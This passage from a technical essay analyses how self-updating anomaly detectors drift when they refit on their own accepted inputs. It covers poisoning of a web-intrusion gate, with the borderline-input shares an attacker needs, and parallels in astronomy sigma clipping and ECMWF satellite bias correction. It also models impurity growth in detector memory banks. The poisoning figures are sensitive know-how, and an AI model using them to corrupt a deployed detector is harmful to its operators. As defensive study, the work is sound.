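If $a$ is zero, this reduces to $v/(1-v)$. A limit of 0.5 per cent gives 0.058 radii for a 5 per cent share and 0.117 for a 10 per cent share. Raising the limit to 1 per cent gives 0.063 and 0.122. A strict limit therefore keeps the guarantee close to the simple one without assuming that the gate admits every ordinary input.

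The proof assumes that the original gate would have accepted all ordinary inputs, and that these inputs lie symmetrically about the starting centre along the direction of creep. The example gate breaks the first condition slightly, since 0.27 per cent of its ordinary inputs start outside the accepted region. Its resting places, 0.054 and 0.115 radii, still fall below the bounds for a limit of 0.5 per cent.

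At higher shares, the formula greatly overstates how far the centre can move in the example. With a 30 per cent share and a limit of 0.5 per cent, it allows 0.44 radii. But the gate's false-alarm rate reaches 0.5 per cent when the centre gets to 0.40, or 0.13 radii, so an exact measurement would trigger the reset there, whatever the share. This tighter limit exists because some ordinary inputs lie near the edge of the accepted region. If they all lay between −1 and 1, the centre could move to 2 without causing any false alarms.

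In practice someone has to estimate the rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching incoming training data, for example for 24 hours, and refitting only once there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence.

### The limit tested on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on the web requests they had used to measure creep under full control. They drew the 2,950 ordinary requests at random from 145,069 recorded ones, and the 20 kinds of attack comprised 69 separate examples. They first calculated how large a borderline share each kind of attack would need, using its distance from the accepted region (0.06 to 0.18 radii). If that distance is $D$ radii, the centre must move at least that far, so the ceiling gives a critical share of

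$$v_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The share each attack needed, averaged over ten repetitions, ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. Five kinds of attack needed less than 10 per cent, and the other fifteen needed between 13 and 15.2. Kloft and Laskov point out that even these shares could be impractical for an attacker to produce on a busy site. An attacker might easily reach 5.5 per cent on a site with few visitors.

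To choose a false-alarm limit, they ran the gate on mixtures with different shares and recorded the highest false-alarm rate over 10,000 arrivals. They chose 0.5 per cent as a level that would not disrupt normal operation. They measured the rate on 500 ordinary requests kept aside, which makes the measurement quite coarse, since a third rejection raises it to 0.6 per cent and over the limit.

They then simulated the stream for two of the attacks and recorded how far the centre moved. The most distant attack, on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, needed a displacement of 0.18 radii. Its predicted critical share was 15.2 per cent, and the gate held at 5, 10 and 14 per cent and failed at 16. For the closest attack, the predicted critical share was 5.5 per cent, and the gate held at 4.5 and failed at 6. These predictions use the simple ceiling. The fuller bound, with the 0.5 per cent limit included,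 lowers them to about 14.8 and 5.0 per cent, which fit the results equally well.

These two tests closely bracket the predicted shares, on high-dimensional data that are far from normally distributed. They support the ceiling well at displacements below 0.2 radii, where the gate still admits nearly all ordinary inputs. Neither test comes near a tipping point, so only the calculation supports the runaway. There is also little work to compare them with, at least for industrial systems. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* notes that corrupted training data has received much less direct study there than inputs designed to evade a finished detector.

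### Bursts, quiet nights and wrong estimates

The ceiling requires each arriving input to be borderline with the same probability. An average over a day or a week is not enough. Suppose 500 of the example gate's next 10,000 inputs, or 5 per cent, are borderline. If they are spread evenly, they move the centre by about 0.05 radii. If all 500 arrive first, they move it by 0.5 radii, to 1.5, and the gate then accepts inputs at 3.5 for about 1,500 arrivals before ordinary data bring the centre back far enough to exclude them.

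Limits on the number of bad inputs are similarly weak because, as Wang and Feizi (2023) argue in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, someone who can post more material online or pose as many users may exceed any assumed number within a short time. They propose measuring an attack by its duration, the time from its first contaminated sample to its last, and its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began. Both measures rely on timestamps that the sender cannot forge. The growth laws for unbroken runs limit how far an attack of a given duration can move the centre. A burst of $L$ arrivals moves it by at most $L/n$ radii under the average-out rule and $\ln(1+L/m)$ radii with full memory, where $m$ is the number of points already stored when the burst begins. A long record of ordinary data therefore protects much better against a burst than against a steady share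 of bad inputs.

The borderline share can also rise because ordinary traffic falls. Suppose the example gate receives 95 ordinary and 5 borderline inputs a minute during the day. For eight hours at night, the ordinary traffic drops to 5 a minute while the borderline traffic stays the same. Over the full 24 hours the share is only 7 per cent, and a constant share of that size would leave the centre near 0.24. But at night the share is 50 per cent, well above the tipping point. By morning the centre has reached about 5.2, and the gate rejects almost 99 per cent of ordinary inputs. The returning daytime traffic can't pull the centre back, because the centre is already past 4.54, the far balance point for a 5 per cent share. The gate keeps moving away, even though it could have withstood a 5 per cent share indefinitely from its starting position.

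A longer memory would help, although it wouldn't change the ceiling. With 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the same night would move the centre only to about 0.8, and the daytime inputs would bring it back. The memory has to be long compared with the number of inputs arriving in a quiet period, so that the gate responds to something close to the average share.

Finally, someone has to know the share of borderline inputs, and the gate's own records don't show it because they list every admitted input as ordinary. The closest quantity that researchers try to estimate is the contamination factor, the proportion of anomalies in an unlabelled dataset. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) write in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that "there are no good methods" for estimating it. Their own method combines several detectors to produce a range of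 plausible values, and they found those ranges well calibrated on 22 datasets. It still depends on at least some detectors flagging the anomalies, which is least likely for inputs just inside the edge of the accepted region. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) adds that data collection and labelling errors can distort the estimate.

Labels help in estimating contamination, but a small number of them leaves a wide margin of error. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) estimated contamination from 40 labelled examples on two image datasets, where the true proportion ranged from 1 to 45 per cent. Most estimates were within their error bars of the true value, and the errors grew somewhat as the proportion rose. The paper cites an earlier finding that its kind of detector still works well if the assumed proportion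 is wrong by up to five percentage points.

A five-point difference in the true share can matter a great deal for a self-updating gate. A true share of 10 per cent instead of 5 roughly doubles the ceiling, and at 35 per cent instead of 30 the example gate never settles. Forty randomly chosen labels are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, because at a true share of 10 per cent the sampling error alone has a standard deviation of nearly five points.

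## How refitting changes the size and shape of the accepted region

A self-updating gate can drift even if every arriving input is ordinary. The calculations so far kept the radius at 3 and moved only the centre, but many gates also recompute the radius from the inputs they have accepted. Because the gate has already rejected the most unusual ordinary inputs, the new radius tends to be too small.

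### Trimming the same tail repeatedly

Suppose the gate collects a batch of accepted inputs, resets its threshold to the 99th percentile of their distances from the centre, and then starts a new batch. Computed from all ordinary inputs, this threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Computed from accepted inputs, it cuts another 1 per cent off whatever the previous threshold left. If the gate accepted all ordinary data at first, the fraction it accepts after $t$ refits is

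$$C_t = 0.99^{t},$$

which is 90 per cent after 10 refits and 37 per cent after 100. The result doesn't depend on the score or the distribution of the data, since a percentile uses only ranks. With the 95 per cent threshold common in nearest-neighbour gates, coverage halves in about 14 refits.

The example gate's radius falls from 3 to 2.49 at the first refit, then to 1.65 after 10 refits, 0.85 after 50 and 0.47 after 100. At each refit, 99 per cent of the gate's stored data pass the new threshold, so a check against those data does not reveal the shrinkage.

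Memory sets the pace here too. If the gate refits after every admission and keeps the latest 1,000 points, those points are on average 500 admissions old and passed slightly wider thresholds. Coverage then falls by about 1 per cent per 500 admissions, and reaches 37 per cent after roughly 50,000. A gate that starts with 1,000 points and keeps everything shrinks far more slowly. Its coverage is

$$C = 0.99\left(\frac{N}{1{,}000}\right)^{-0.0101}$$

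when it holds $N$ points, or 92 per cent at a million.

Taking the percentile over all arrivals, including rejected ones, would stop the shrinkage. But out-of-distribution inputs would then affect the threshold, and the gate would reject 1 per cent of arrivals regardless of how many were out-of-distribution.

### Refitting the spread

Another common rule sets the radius to $k$ times the standard deviation of the stored data. The example gate's radius of 3 corresponds to $k=3$. Let $s$ be the gate's current estimate of the standard deviation, where the true value is 1. The gate accepts inputs between $-a$ and $a$, with $a=ks$. If the next refit uses a large batch of accepted inputs, the new variance is that of a normal distribution with both tails cut off:

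$$V(a)=\frac{\int_{-a}^{a}x^{2}\varphi(x)\,dx}{\int_{-a}^{a}\varphi(x)\,dx}=1-\frac{2a\,\varphi(a)}{2\Phi(a)-1}.$$

The second form comes from integrating by parts, using the fact that the derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\varphi(x)$. Each refit therefore turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$ by the rule

$$s_{t+1}^{2}=V(k\,s_t).$$

Starting from the correct value, $s=1$, the recursion gives these results:

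| Cut, $k$ | Spread after one refit | Spread at rest | Ordinary inputs accepted at first | Accepted at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.726 | 95.4% | 85.3% |
| 1.8 | 0.833 | 0.420 | 92.8% | 55.0% |
| $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ | 0.815 | 0 | 91.7% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.743 | 0 | 86.6% | 0% |

Repeated refitting with a 3-sigma cut is almost harmless. With a 2-sigma cut, it removes about a quarter of the spread, most of it within five refits, and raises the false-alarm rate from 4.6 to 14.7 per cent. The shrinking stops when the new cut falls exactly where the last one did.

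The limit at $\sqrt3$ comes from the shape of what remains. The middle of a normal distribution is nearly flat, and a flat distribution from $-a$ to $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so its edges lie $\sqrt3$ standard deviations from the centre. The middle of a normal distribution is always slightly peaked, which makes its variance a little smaller than $a^2/3$. It follows that

$$s_{t+1}<\frac{k}{\sqrt3}\,s_t.$$

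With $k=1.5$, each refit removes more than 13 per cent of the spread, and the accepted region shrinks towards a point. With $k=\sqrt3$, it also shrinks towards a point, but slowly, and about 15 per cent of the spread is left after 100 refits.

If the ordinary data are normally distributed, an engineer can correct for the lost variance by dividing each new variance by $V(k)$, which is 0.774 for a 2-sigma cut. Refitting then leaves a gate that has the true spread unchanged. If the data have heavier or lighter tails, the factor is wrong and the gate settles at some other width.

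Foreign inputs near the edges have the opposite effect. Suppose a fraction $w$ of accepted inputs lies at the edges, half on each side, so that the centre stays put. Each adds $k^2s^2$ to the average squared distance, and the spread comes to rest where

$$s^{2}=\frac{(1-w)\,V(ks)}{1-wk^{2}}.$$

In the example, a share of 5 per cent widens the radius from 3 to 3.9, and a share of 10 per cent widens it to 9. At one ninth, or 11.1 per cent, the radius never settles. When the radius was fixed and all the borderline inputs came from one side, the example centre could withstand a share of up to 32.5 per cent. Widening also lowers the false-alarm rate, which would look like an improvement to an engineer watching that rate. A smaller $k$ raises the critical share, $1/k^2$, but makes the gate shrink more when the data are clean.

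### The same loop in astronomy

Astronomers deliberately use this recursion, which they call sigma clipping, to remove bright objects from an image before measuring its background noise. GNU Astronomy Utilities' *Sigma clipping* describes a loop that computes the median and standard deviation, deletes everything more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the median, and repeats. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the standard deviation has nearly stopped changing. The version in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, continues until no value lies outside the updated range. Its default cut is 4 standard deviations, wide enough that truncation reduces the standard deviation of normally distributed data by only about 0.05 per cent.

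We can check the formula against a worked example in the astronomy manual. An image of pure noise had a standard deviation of 10.01, and a second image, with a very bright disc added, had a standard deviation of 28.9. One round of 3-sigma clipping reduced the second figure to 10.72, and another reduced it to 9.94. By the formula, a cut at three times 10.72 should reduce a true standard deviation of 10.01 to 9.94, which matches. The loop then stopped because the last change was less than 10 per cent. Further rounds would have reduced the standard deviation to about 9.86.

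Clipping worked less well when the disc was fainter, because the disc's pixels merged with the upper tail of the noise, and the estimate ended at 11.3. Akhlaghi and Ichikawa (2015), in *Noise Based Detection and Segmentation of Nebulous Objects*, conclude that sigma clipping is useful only against bright outliers with very sharp boundaries, such as the tracks of cosmic rays. A refitted gate has the same weakness, since it rejects inputs far outside the accepted region but lets in moderate outliers, which widen the estimate.

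The manual recommends replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their own median, because outliers affect it less. It also shrinks less when the gate is refit. If the gate scales it to match the standard deviation of normal data and cuts at 2, the estimated spread settles at 0.93 of the true spread, compared with 0.73 when using the standard deviation. The estimate collapses only if the cut is at or below about 1.35.

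Clipping can also delete every point. *Application of signal separation to diffraction image compression and serial crystallography* (2024) reports this for X-ray images, where bright spots from a crystal sit on a faint background. The software assumed Poisson noise, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, and it discarded whole groups of pixels that contained strong spots. For example, if 99 pixels read 1 and one reads 10,000, the mean is 101 and the assumed standard deviation is 10, so no pixel lies within three standard deviations of the mean. The software's later version calculates the standard deviation from the pixel values. It can also set the cut so that clipping would discard only about one pixel from a group that is already normally distributed. For a group of 1,000, that cut is 3.29 standard deviations, and clipping there reduces the standard deviation by less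 than 1 per cent.

### Chains of neighbours

A gate that compares inputs with their nearest stored neighbours can change shape without any change to its threshold. Suppose it accepts anything within a distance $e$ of any stored point, and stores what it accepts. If the outermost stored point is at $M$, the gate accepts an input at $M+e$, then one at $M+2e$, and so on. After $i$ such inputs, the stored data reach

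$$M+ie.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of ordinary points in memory, so unlike in an average, a new point has full influence over its own neighbourhood, however many points the gate holds elsewhere.

For the example data, the largest of 1,000 ordinary values is typically about 3.2, so with $e=0.3$ the gate accepts inputs up to about 3.5. It can accept an input at 9 after accepting as few as 19 others. The fixed-memory gate with a centre and a radius must accept at least 2,000 others, because its centre has to reach 6 first.

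Ordinary inputs don't shorten a chain either, because they add points in the middle of the region without removing the outer ones. Only deletion can shorten it. Without deletion, the gate still accepts everything it accepted before, so its false-alarm rate doesn't rise. If the memory drops its oldest points, the first links in the chain eventually disappear. But if inputs keep arriving at the far end, new points replace the ones dropped there, and the accepted region can split in two.

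If a failing sensor's readings rose by 0.01 at a time, the accepted region would move with them. The same property lets the gate follow legitimate drift of any shape, which is one reason to use stored neighbours.

A natural defence is to require $k$ stored neighbours within $e$ instead of one. A single foreign point is then not enough to get the next one accepted. In one dimension, the furthest input the gate accepts lies $e$ beyond the $k$-th outermost stored point, so the chain needs $k$ inputs, instead of one, to advance by $e$.

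The real gain is smaller, because a gate that requires more neighbours needs a larger distance $e$ to accept the same inputs. In the example, the tenth largest of 1,000 ordinary values is about 2.3. To keep accepting inputs up to 3.5 with $k=10$, the gate needs $e=1.2$ instead of 0.3. The chain then advances by 0.12 per input, so it is two and a half times slower rather than ten times slower. Reaching an input at 9 takes about 50 inputs instead of 19.

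The defence works better in high dimensions. Where stored points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the distance needed to find $k$ of them grows as $k^{1/d}$, so the speed of the chain changes by a factor of

$$k^{1/d-1}.$$

Using ten neighbours slows the drift about threefold in two dimensions and almost tenfold in a hundred. Storing more ordinary data slows it only by letting the engineer choose a smaller $e$.

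### A feedback loop in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters found a loop of this kind in working software. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) compares each satellite measurement with the value its latest short-range forecast predicts, and calls the difference a departure. Instruments have systematic errors, so the centre subtracts a correction from each departure before checking it. If the corrected departure is too large, the quality check rejects the measurement. The centre then estimates the next correction from the measurements that passed.

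Here, the bias correction corresponds to the gate's centre, and the limit of the quality-control check corresponds to its radius. *Interaction between bias correction and quality control* (Auligné and McNally, 2007) identifies two conditions that set off the feedback: the check misses contamination, or it removes more good data from one side than from the other.

Auligné and McNally illustrated the first in a workshop paper, *Adaptive bias correction of satellite data at ECMWF*, with measurements from a microwave channel sensitive to the surface. Cloud makes these readings too warm and gives the departures a long warm tail. They repeatedly took the mean of the departures within a window around the current correction and re-centred the window on that mean. The correction always settled, but its final value depended on the width of the window, and it moved more slowly when the window was narrow.

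A short calculation explains this. If $f$ is the density of the departures and the window extends a small distance $h$ either side of the current correction $b$, the mean inside it is approximately

$$b+\frac{h^{2}}{3}\,\frac{f'(b)}{f(b)}.$$

The correction moves the mean towards the peak of the distribution, where $f'=0$. Halving the window's width cuts each step to a quarter. A wide window also includes the tail, so its mean settles beyond the peak.

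Han and McNally (2008), in *Bias correction of window channels on microwave and infrared sounders*, found the same behaviour in the full forecasting system. With a limit of 0.7 K, the correction for one satellite started at zero and settled near 0.4 K after about two weeks, although the departures peaked at 0.27 K. The simple simulation ended at nearly the same value, so the full system's other constraints had little effect on this channel. The 0.13 K difference between the correction and the peak mattered because forecasters use the channel to detect cloud. The correction removed much of the cloud signal and made some clear scenes look wrong.

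Han and McNally then narrowed the limit to 0.2 K for data used to estimate the correction and left the other checks unchanged. The system rejected more measurements in cloudy areas and used slightly more in clear ones. Short- to medium-range forecasts improved on average over more than 60 cases. However, the correction took several weeks to settle.

#### Drift without bad data

The second condition can occur without contamination. Suppose the example gate accepts inputs from 1 below its centre to 3 above it, and refits the centre on what it accepts. Ordinary inputs alone move the centre to 0.28 at the first refit and eventually to 0.52, and the share of them that the gate accepts falls from 84 to 69 per cent. If the lower limit is only 0.5 below the centre, the centre settles at 1.63 and the share falls from 69 to 13 per cent.

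Auligné and McNally saw this in a water-vapour channel of the infrared instrument AIRS. Cloud makes infrared readings colder, and errors in the forecast model could look similar, so a cautious cloud check rejected most of the cold departures and left a sample that was too warm. Each warm correction then made the next measurements look colder, and hence cloudier. In a one-month experiment, the correction drifted away from its starting value and the number of accepted measurements fell dramatically.

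Their remedy was to estimate the correction from the mode, the peak of the distribution, instead of the mean. In the simple simulation, this converged immediately to the same value for every window, as long as the peak started inside the window. But the mode works only for a single constant correction, and ECMWF's corrections can vary with the viewing angle and the state of the atmosphere. Auligné and McNally therefore proposed a "pseudo-mode", a mean that weights each measurement by the height of the histogram at its departure, so that measurements in the thin tail count for little. The pseudo-mode was less stable than the true mode but less sensitive to the window than the ordinary mean.

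#### Observations that hold the correction in place

In 2006 ECMWF also changed how it computes corrections by introducing variational bias correction (VarBC), which estimates them together with the state of the atmosphere. The system looks for the combination of temperatures, winds and corrections that best fits all observations and the previous forecast. A satellite correction is penalized if it would worsen the fit to weather balloon data. Balloon data can act as a check because VarBC doesn't adjust it to agree with the model. Forecasters call such data anchoring observations.

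ECMWF wanted automatic updates despite the risk of drift because about 30 instruments were supplying more than 500 channels, too many to retune by hand (McNally, 2006, *A variational approach to satellite bias correction*). Automatic updates also dealt well with sudden faults. When a channel's readings jumped in November 1986, apparently because of solar flares, the check at first rejected most of them. Dee reports in *Adaptive bias correction of radiance data* that in a rerun of that period with VarBC, the number accepted returned to normal within a few days.

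VarBC greatly reduced the drift in the water-vapour channel but made a surface-sensitive infrared channel worse. A correction computed separately for that channel had barely moved, but VarBC changed the correction to improve the overall fit, and this set off the feedback with a simple 0.5 K check. After a month the check was rejecting mostly warm departures instead of cold ones, and cloud images from a separate sensor confirmed that more cloudy measurements were getting through. Han and McNally explain that such channels are weakly protected because only satellites observe the surface signal and VarBC corrects all of them, so no independent data constrain the corrections.

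*Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation* (Han and Bormann, 2016) measured the effect of removing an anchor. ECMWF normally leaves the highest temperature channel of its AMSU-A microwave instruments uncorrected because the forecast model has large errors at that altitude. When VarBC was allowed to correct the channel freely, the correction drifted over five months to about −2.3 K on one satellite and −1.6 K on another, with no clear sign of settling. Adding a penalty for large corrections held them near −0.6 K and zero, respectively. The drift came from errors in the model, not from the quality check, and the experiment deliberately sped it up by weakening the limit on change per update, but the result still shows how much the fixed channel was contributing to stability.

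Limiting the change per update gives little protection by itself. According to the data-assimilation volume of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), VarBC gives the previous correction the weight of a chosen number of new observations, which corresponds to the memory length $n$. Satellites usually supply so many measurements per update that the previous correction has little influence unless the chosen number is extremely large.

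The centre therefore relies on several safeguards. ECMWF (2020) lists balloons, measurements of GPS signals bent by the atmosphere, and the uncorrected AMSU-A channel as anchors. It also describes automatic alarms that compare each day's corrections with fixed limits and with adjustable limits learned from past data. The training slides *Observational bias correction in data assimilation* (Bormann, Hersbach and colleagues, 2023) assign the adjustable limits to sudden changes and the fixed ones to slow drift. An adjustable limit could shift with the data during a slow drift.

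The UK's Met Office planned a more direct separation. Cameron and Bell (2016), in *The testing and planned implementation of variational bias correction (VarBC)*, write that VarBC would adjust only the channels whose data enter the forecast. Channels used solely for quality control would keep corrections from the older system. VarBC would then not adjust the quality check's own inputs, though the older corrections would still need maintenance.

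ECMWF still uses one-sided selection. The observations volume of its *IFS Documentation* (2026) says that when the system thins clear-sky satellite data, it keeps the warmest readings to remove cloud that earlier checks missed. This reduces contamination but can also make the sample warmer than clear sky really is. Bormann and colleagues still warned in 2023 that VarBC, quality checks and lopsided departures can together cause unwanted drift.

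## When wrong admissions make further wrong admissions likelier

Some recent detectors store test inputs in a memory bank and compare later inputs with them, so one wrong entry can change how they score inputs similar to it. If wrong entries make further wrong entries more likely, errors can multiply. In July 2026, Balachandran modelled this process and measured it on simplified versions of two published detectors, AdaODD and OODD.

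### What AdaODD and OODD store

AdaODD, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, starts by storing the feature vectors of its training data. It scores a test input by its average distance to the $k$ nearest stored vectors and classifies it as an outlier if that distance exceeds a cut-off, which is set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary data. If the distance is more than $\gamma$ times the cut-off, AdaODD stores the input as an outlier and multiplies later distances to it by a penalty of 5 or 10. If the distance is less than the cut-off divided by $\gamma$, AdaODD stores the input as ordinary. It discards inputs in between. The published algorithm never deletes a stored vector.

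For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, $\gamma$ was 1.5, so AdaODD discarded inputs between 0.67 and 1.5 times the cut-off. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, $\gamma$ was 1, so there was no gap and the bank stored every test input.

On ImageNet, AdaODD accepted 16 per cent of outliers, compared with 54 per cent for a plain nearest-neighbour detector. Zhang and colleagues then ran ordinary images through the altered bank, which accepted about 93 per cent of them instead of 95. With $\gamma$ at 1.2, it accepted nearly 95 per cent of ordinary images but also 38 per cent of outliers. The streams in these tests contained only outliers, so AdaODD could not store an ordinary input as an outlier. Mixing ordinary images into the CIFAR-10 streams barely changed the results.

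Another of their experiments shows how much a bank's contents can matter. They scored each input by comparing its distance to stored outliers with its distance to ordinary examples, and measured the score's AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The average was 0.998 with a bank of known outliers, but 0.018 with a bank that the detector had filled itself, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the bank being empty at the start and to wrongly stored inputs, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

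*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses two dictionaries of feature vectors: a fixed one of ordinary training examples, and one that collects likely outliers during use. Once the outlier dictionary is full, a new input replaces its most ordinary-looking entry only if the input resembles the fixed dictionary less than that entry does. An input's final score combines its similarity to both dictionaries.

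Admission to OODD's outlier dictionary therefore depends only on the fixed dictionary. A wrong entry can distort the final scores of later inputs, but it doesn't make similar inputs more likely to enter.

The dictionary can still fill with ordinary inputs if outliers are rare. It holds 2,048 entries for ImageNet, so if 1 per cent of the stream are outliers, filling it with outliers alone would take at least 204,800 inputs. Yang and colleagues found that very large dictionaries collected more ordinary data and detected outliers less well.

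Correct entries can also raise the false-alarm rate. *TINS* (2026) examines a detector that scores an image by dividing its similarity to known classes by a total that includes its similarity to a bank of descriptions foreign to those classes. Adding descriptions increases that total, which lowers the scores of ordinary images.

### How impurity grows

Balachandran's model tracks one number, the impurity $p$, which is the fraction of the bank's entries that the detector admitted wrongly. In a bank of ordinary examples the wrong entries are outliers, and in an outlier dictionary they are ordinary inputs. Suppose the detector adds $k$ entries, $w$ of them wrong, and the bank then holds $N$. Its impurity changes by

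$$p'-p=\frac{k}{N}\left(\frac{w}{k}-p\right).$$

Impurity rises if the new entries contain a larger share of wrong ones than the old entries do, and falls if they contain a smaller share. The model assumes that the expected share of wrong entries among new admissions, $q(p)$, depends only on the current impurity $p$. The expected change in impurity is then $\frac{k}{N}\,(q(p)-p)$, which is zero when $q(p)=p$.

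The simplest case is a straight line,

$$q(p)=a+bp.$$

Here $a$ is the error rate of a clean bank, and $b$ measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. If $b$ is below 1, impurity settles at

$$p^{*}=\frac{a}{1-b},$$

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Without feedback the impurity would be $a$. Those errors add $ab$ more, which add another $ab^2$, and the whole series sums to $a/(1-b)$. Balachandran compares $b$ to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If $b$ is 1 or more, the bank eventually fills with errors, however small $a$ is, as long as it isn't zero.

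The table gives three cases. The last column assumes a memory of 1,000 entries that starts clean and deletes at random.

| Error rate of a clean bank, $a$ | Feedback, $b$ | Impurity at rest | Admissions to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% | 1,390 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 20% | 6,930 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 100% | 13,860 |

With a clean bank, the gate makes the same number of mistakes in the first two cases, but stronger feedback makes the final impurity five times as high. Impurity also takes longer to approach that level, so a short test can miss most of the damage. The rise is slower still in a bank that keeps everything. For impurity to get halfway to its final level, the bank has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/(1-b)}$, which is 4 when $b$ is 0.5 and 1,024 when $b$ is 0.9.

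A bank can also become purer as it admits new examples. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) tested an image classifier that keeps a small memory for each class, starting with every memory filled with examples of other classes. As the classifier replaced entries during use, impurity fell from 100 per cent to 34 per cent with one network and 27 per cent with another. In the model's terms, $q(1)$ was well below 1, so even a memory containing only wrong examples admitted many correct ones. The classifier was sorting known classes, which may be easier than recognising unknown ones.

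### A sudden jump

If the curve $q(p)$ is S-shaped and steep enough in the middle, it can cross the line $q=p$ three times. The outer crossings are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. Balachandran proves that if wrong admissions gradually become more likely, the lower stable crossing eventually disappears and impurity jumps to the upper one. Reversing the change by the same amount doesn't bring impurity back down.

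The example gate can behave this way. Suppose the foreign inputs are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The gate at first accepts 2.3 per cent of them. With its centre at 0.5 it accepts 7 per cent, and with its centre at 2 it accepts half. Let $u$ be the foreign share of arrivals and $P(d)$ the average pull of a normal group of inputs whose mean lies a distance $d$ from the centre. This is the same function that gave the pull of ordinary inputs earlier. The centre $c$ is at rest when

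$$u\,P(5-c)=(1-u)\,P(c).$$

If the gate starts at 0, it settles as follows:

| Foreign share of arrivals | Resting centre | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 | 3% |
| 70% | 0.25 | 9% |
| 73% | 0.38 | 13% |
| 75% | 4.98 | 99% |

The gate's centre jumps when foreign inputs make up about 74 per cent of traffic, and it returns only if their share then falls below about 26 per cent. The share needed for the jump is very high because the gate rejects nearly all foreign inputs at first, but ordinary traffic can drop enough on a quiet night for foreign inputs to reach that share.

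Balachandran's experiments did not reach this case. The measured curves were nearly straight, and no run changed the outlier share partway through, which is needed to test whether impurity fails to return to its earlier level.

### What the experiments measured

Balachandran tested detectors modeled on AdaODD and OODD, not the originals. The "AdaODD-style" bank stored a fixed fraction of each batch that looked most ordinary, while the "OODD-style" dictionary stored a fixed fraction that looked most foreign. Unlike the original OODD, this dictionary scored candidates partly by their similarity to its existing entries, which creates the feedback.

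The experiments covered 96 settings. Each combined ordinary data, a source of outliers and an encoder, the neural network that turns an input into a feature vector. The encoders came from four families: image classifiers trained on the ordinary data, general-purpose vision models such as CLIP, text models and document models. Outliers made up 1, 5, 10 or 50 per cent of a stream and arrived either steadily or in bursts.

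In bursty streams with at most 10 per cent outliers, updating the outlier dictionary gave an AUROC 0.163 lower on average than leaving it fixed. More than 90 per cent of the dictionary's entries were ordinary inputs. When outliers made up 1 per cent of a bursty stream, updating reduced AUROC in all 96 settings, by as much as 0.41. The detector flagged almost nothing, so the false-alarm rate fell towards zero and did not reveal the loss. A rerun with new random seeds gave a smaller average loss, 0.114, but 84 per cent of runs still got worse.

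The in-distribution bank is the closest of these cases to a gate refit on accepted data. It lost only about 0.026 AUROC on average in the same kind of stream, with a median loss of 0.002. The average loss in the rerun was 0.028. The errors in this bank are outliers admitted by mistake, so few can occur when the stream contains few outliers.

The number of inputs stored made little difference to that result. Balachandran varied the stored fraction from 5 to 50 per cent of each batch in 12 bursty settings with 1 or 5 per cent outliers. The outlier dictionary's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.37, while the in-distribution bank's never exceeded 0.02.

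These figures could understate the harm to a gate that stores everything it accepts, because the tested bank stored only the most ordinary-looking inputs and so left out most borderline ones. AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, so it doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount, even though a fixed threshold would then accept different inputs. The bank's false-alarm rates scattered widely around the 10 per cent target.

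Updating the bank could not have helped much either, since adding thousands of truly ordinary examples changed AUROC by less than 0.005. This doesn't contradict the large improvements that Zhang and colleagues reported, which came from streams with many outliers and a bank that stored those outliers with a penalty.

### How much of the damage is feedback

Balachandran fitted the line $q=a+bp$ to 4.3 million admissions to the outlier dictionary. The fit was very good, and the slope $b$ was between 0.93 and 0.96 in every setting. The overall values, $a=0.048$ and $b=0.947$, give a resting impurity of about 0.91, which is consistent with the experiments.

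These fits combine streams with different outlier shares, so they do not show that feedback multiplied a 5 per cent error rate almost twentyfold. Once a stream settles, the share of wrong new entries equals the impurity by definition, so streams that have settled at different impurities all lie on the line $q=p$. A line fitted through them has a slope near 1 even if there is no feedback within any one stream. Balachandran also attributes the similar slopes to the admission rule rather than to the encoders.

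Separate fits for each outlier share give a clearer picture. The resting impurities below follow from the fitted values:

| Outliers in the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Impurity at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

With 1 per cent outliers there is almost no feedback, and even a clean dictionary would take in 94 per cent wrong entries. The admission rule forces these errors. If a detector must store a tenth of every batch and only a hundredth of the stream is outliers, at least nine in ten stored inputs are ordinary. During a long stretch without outliers, every new entry is wrong. Feedback matters most at 10 per cent outliers, where it raises the share of wrong entries in the settled dictionary from 17 to 74 per cent. With 50 per cent outliers, feedback multiplies the errors tenfold, but from a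 very low starting point.

The worst losses in ranking therefore came largely from a rule that can't reject a whole batch. A gate with an absolute threshold can reject every candidate when none qualifies. Feedback still adds to the damage, and Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, removes that feedback by comparing candidates with frozen data.

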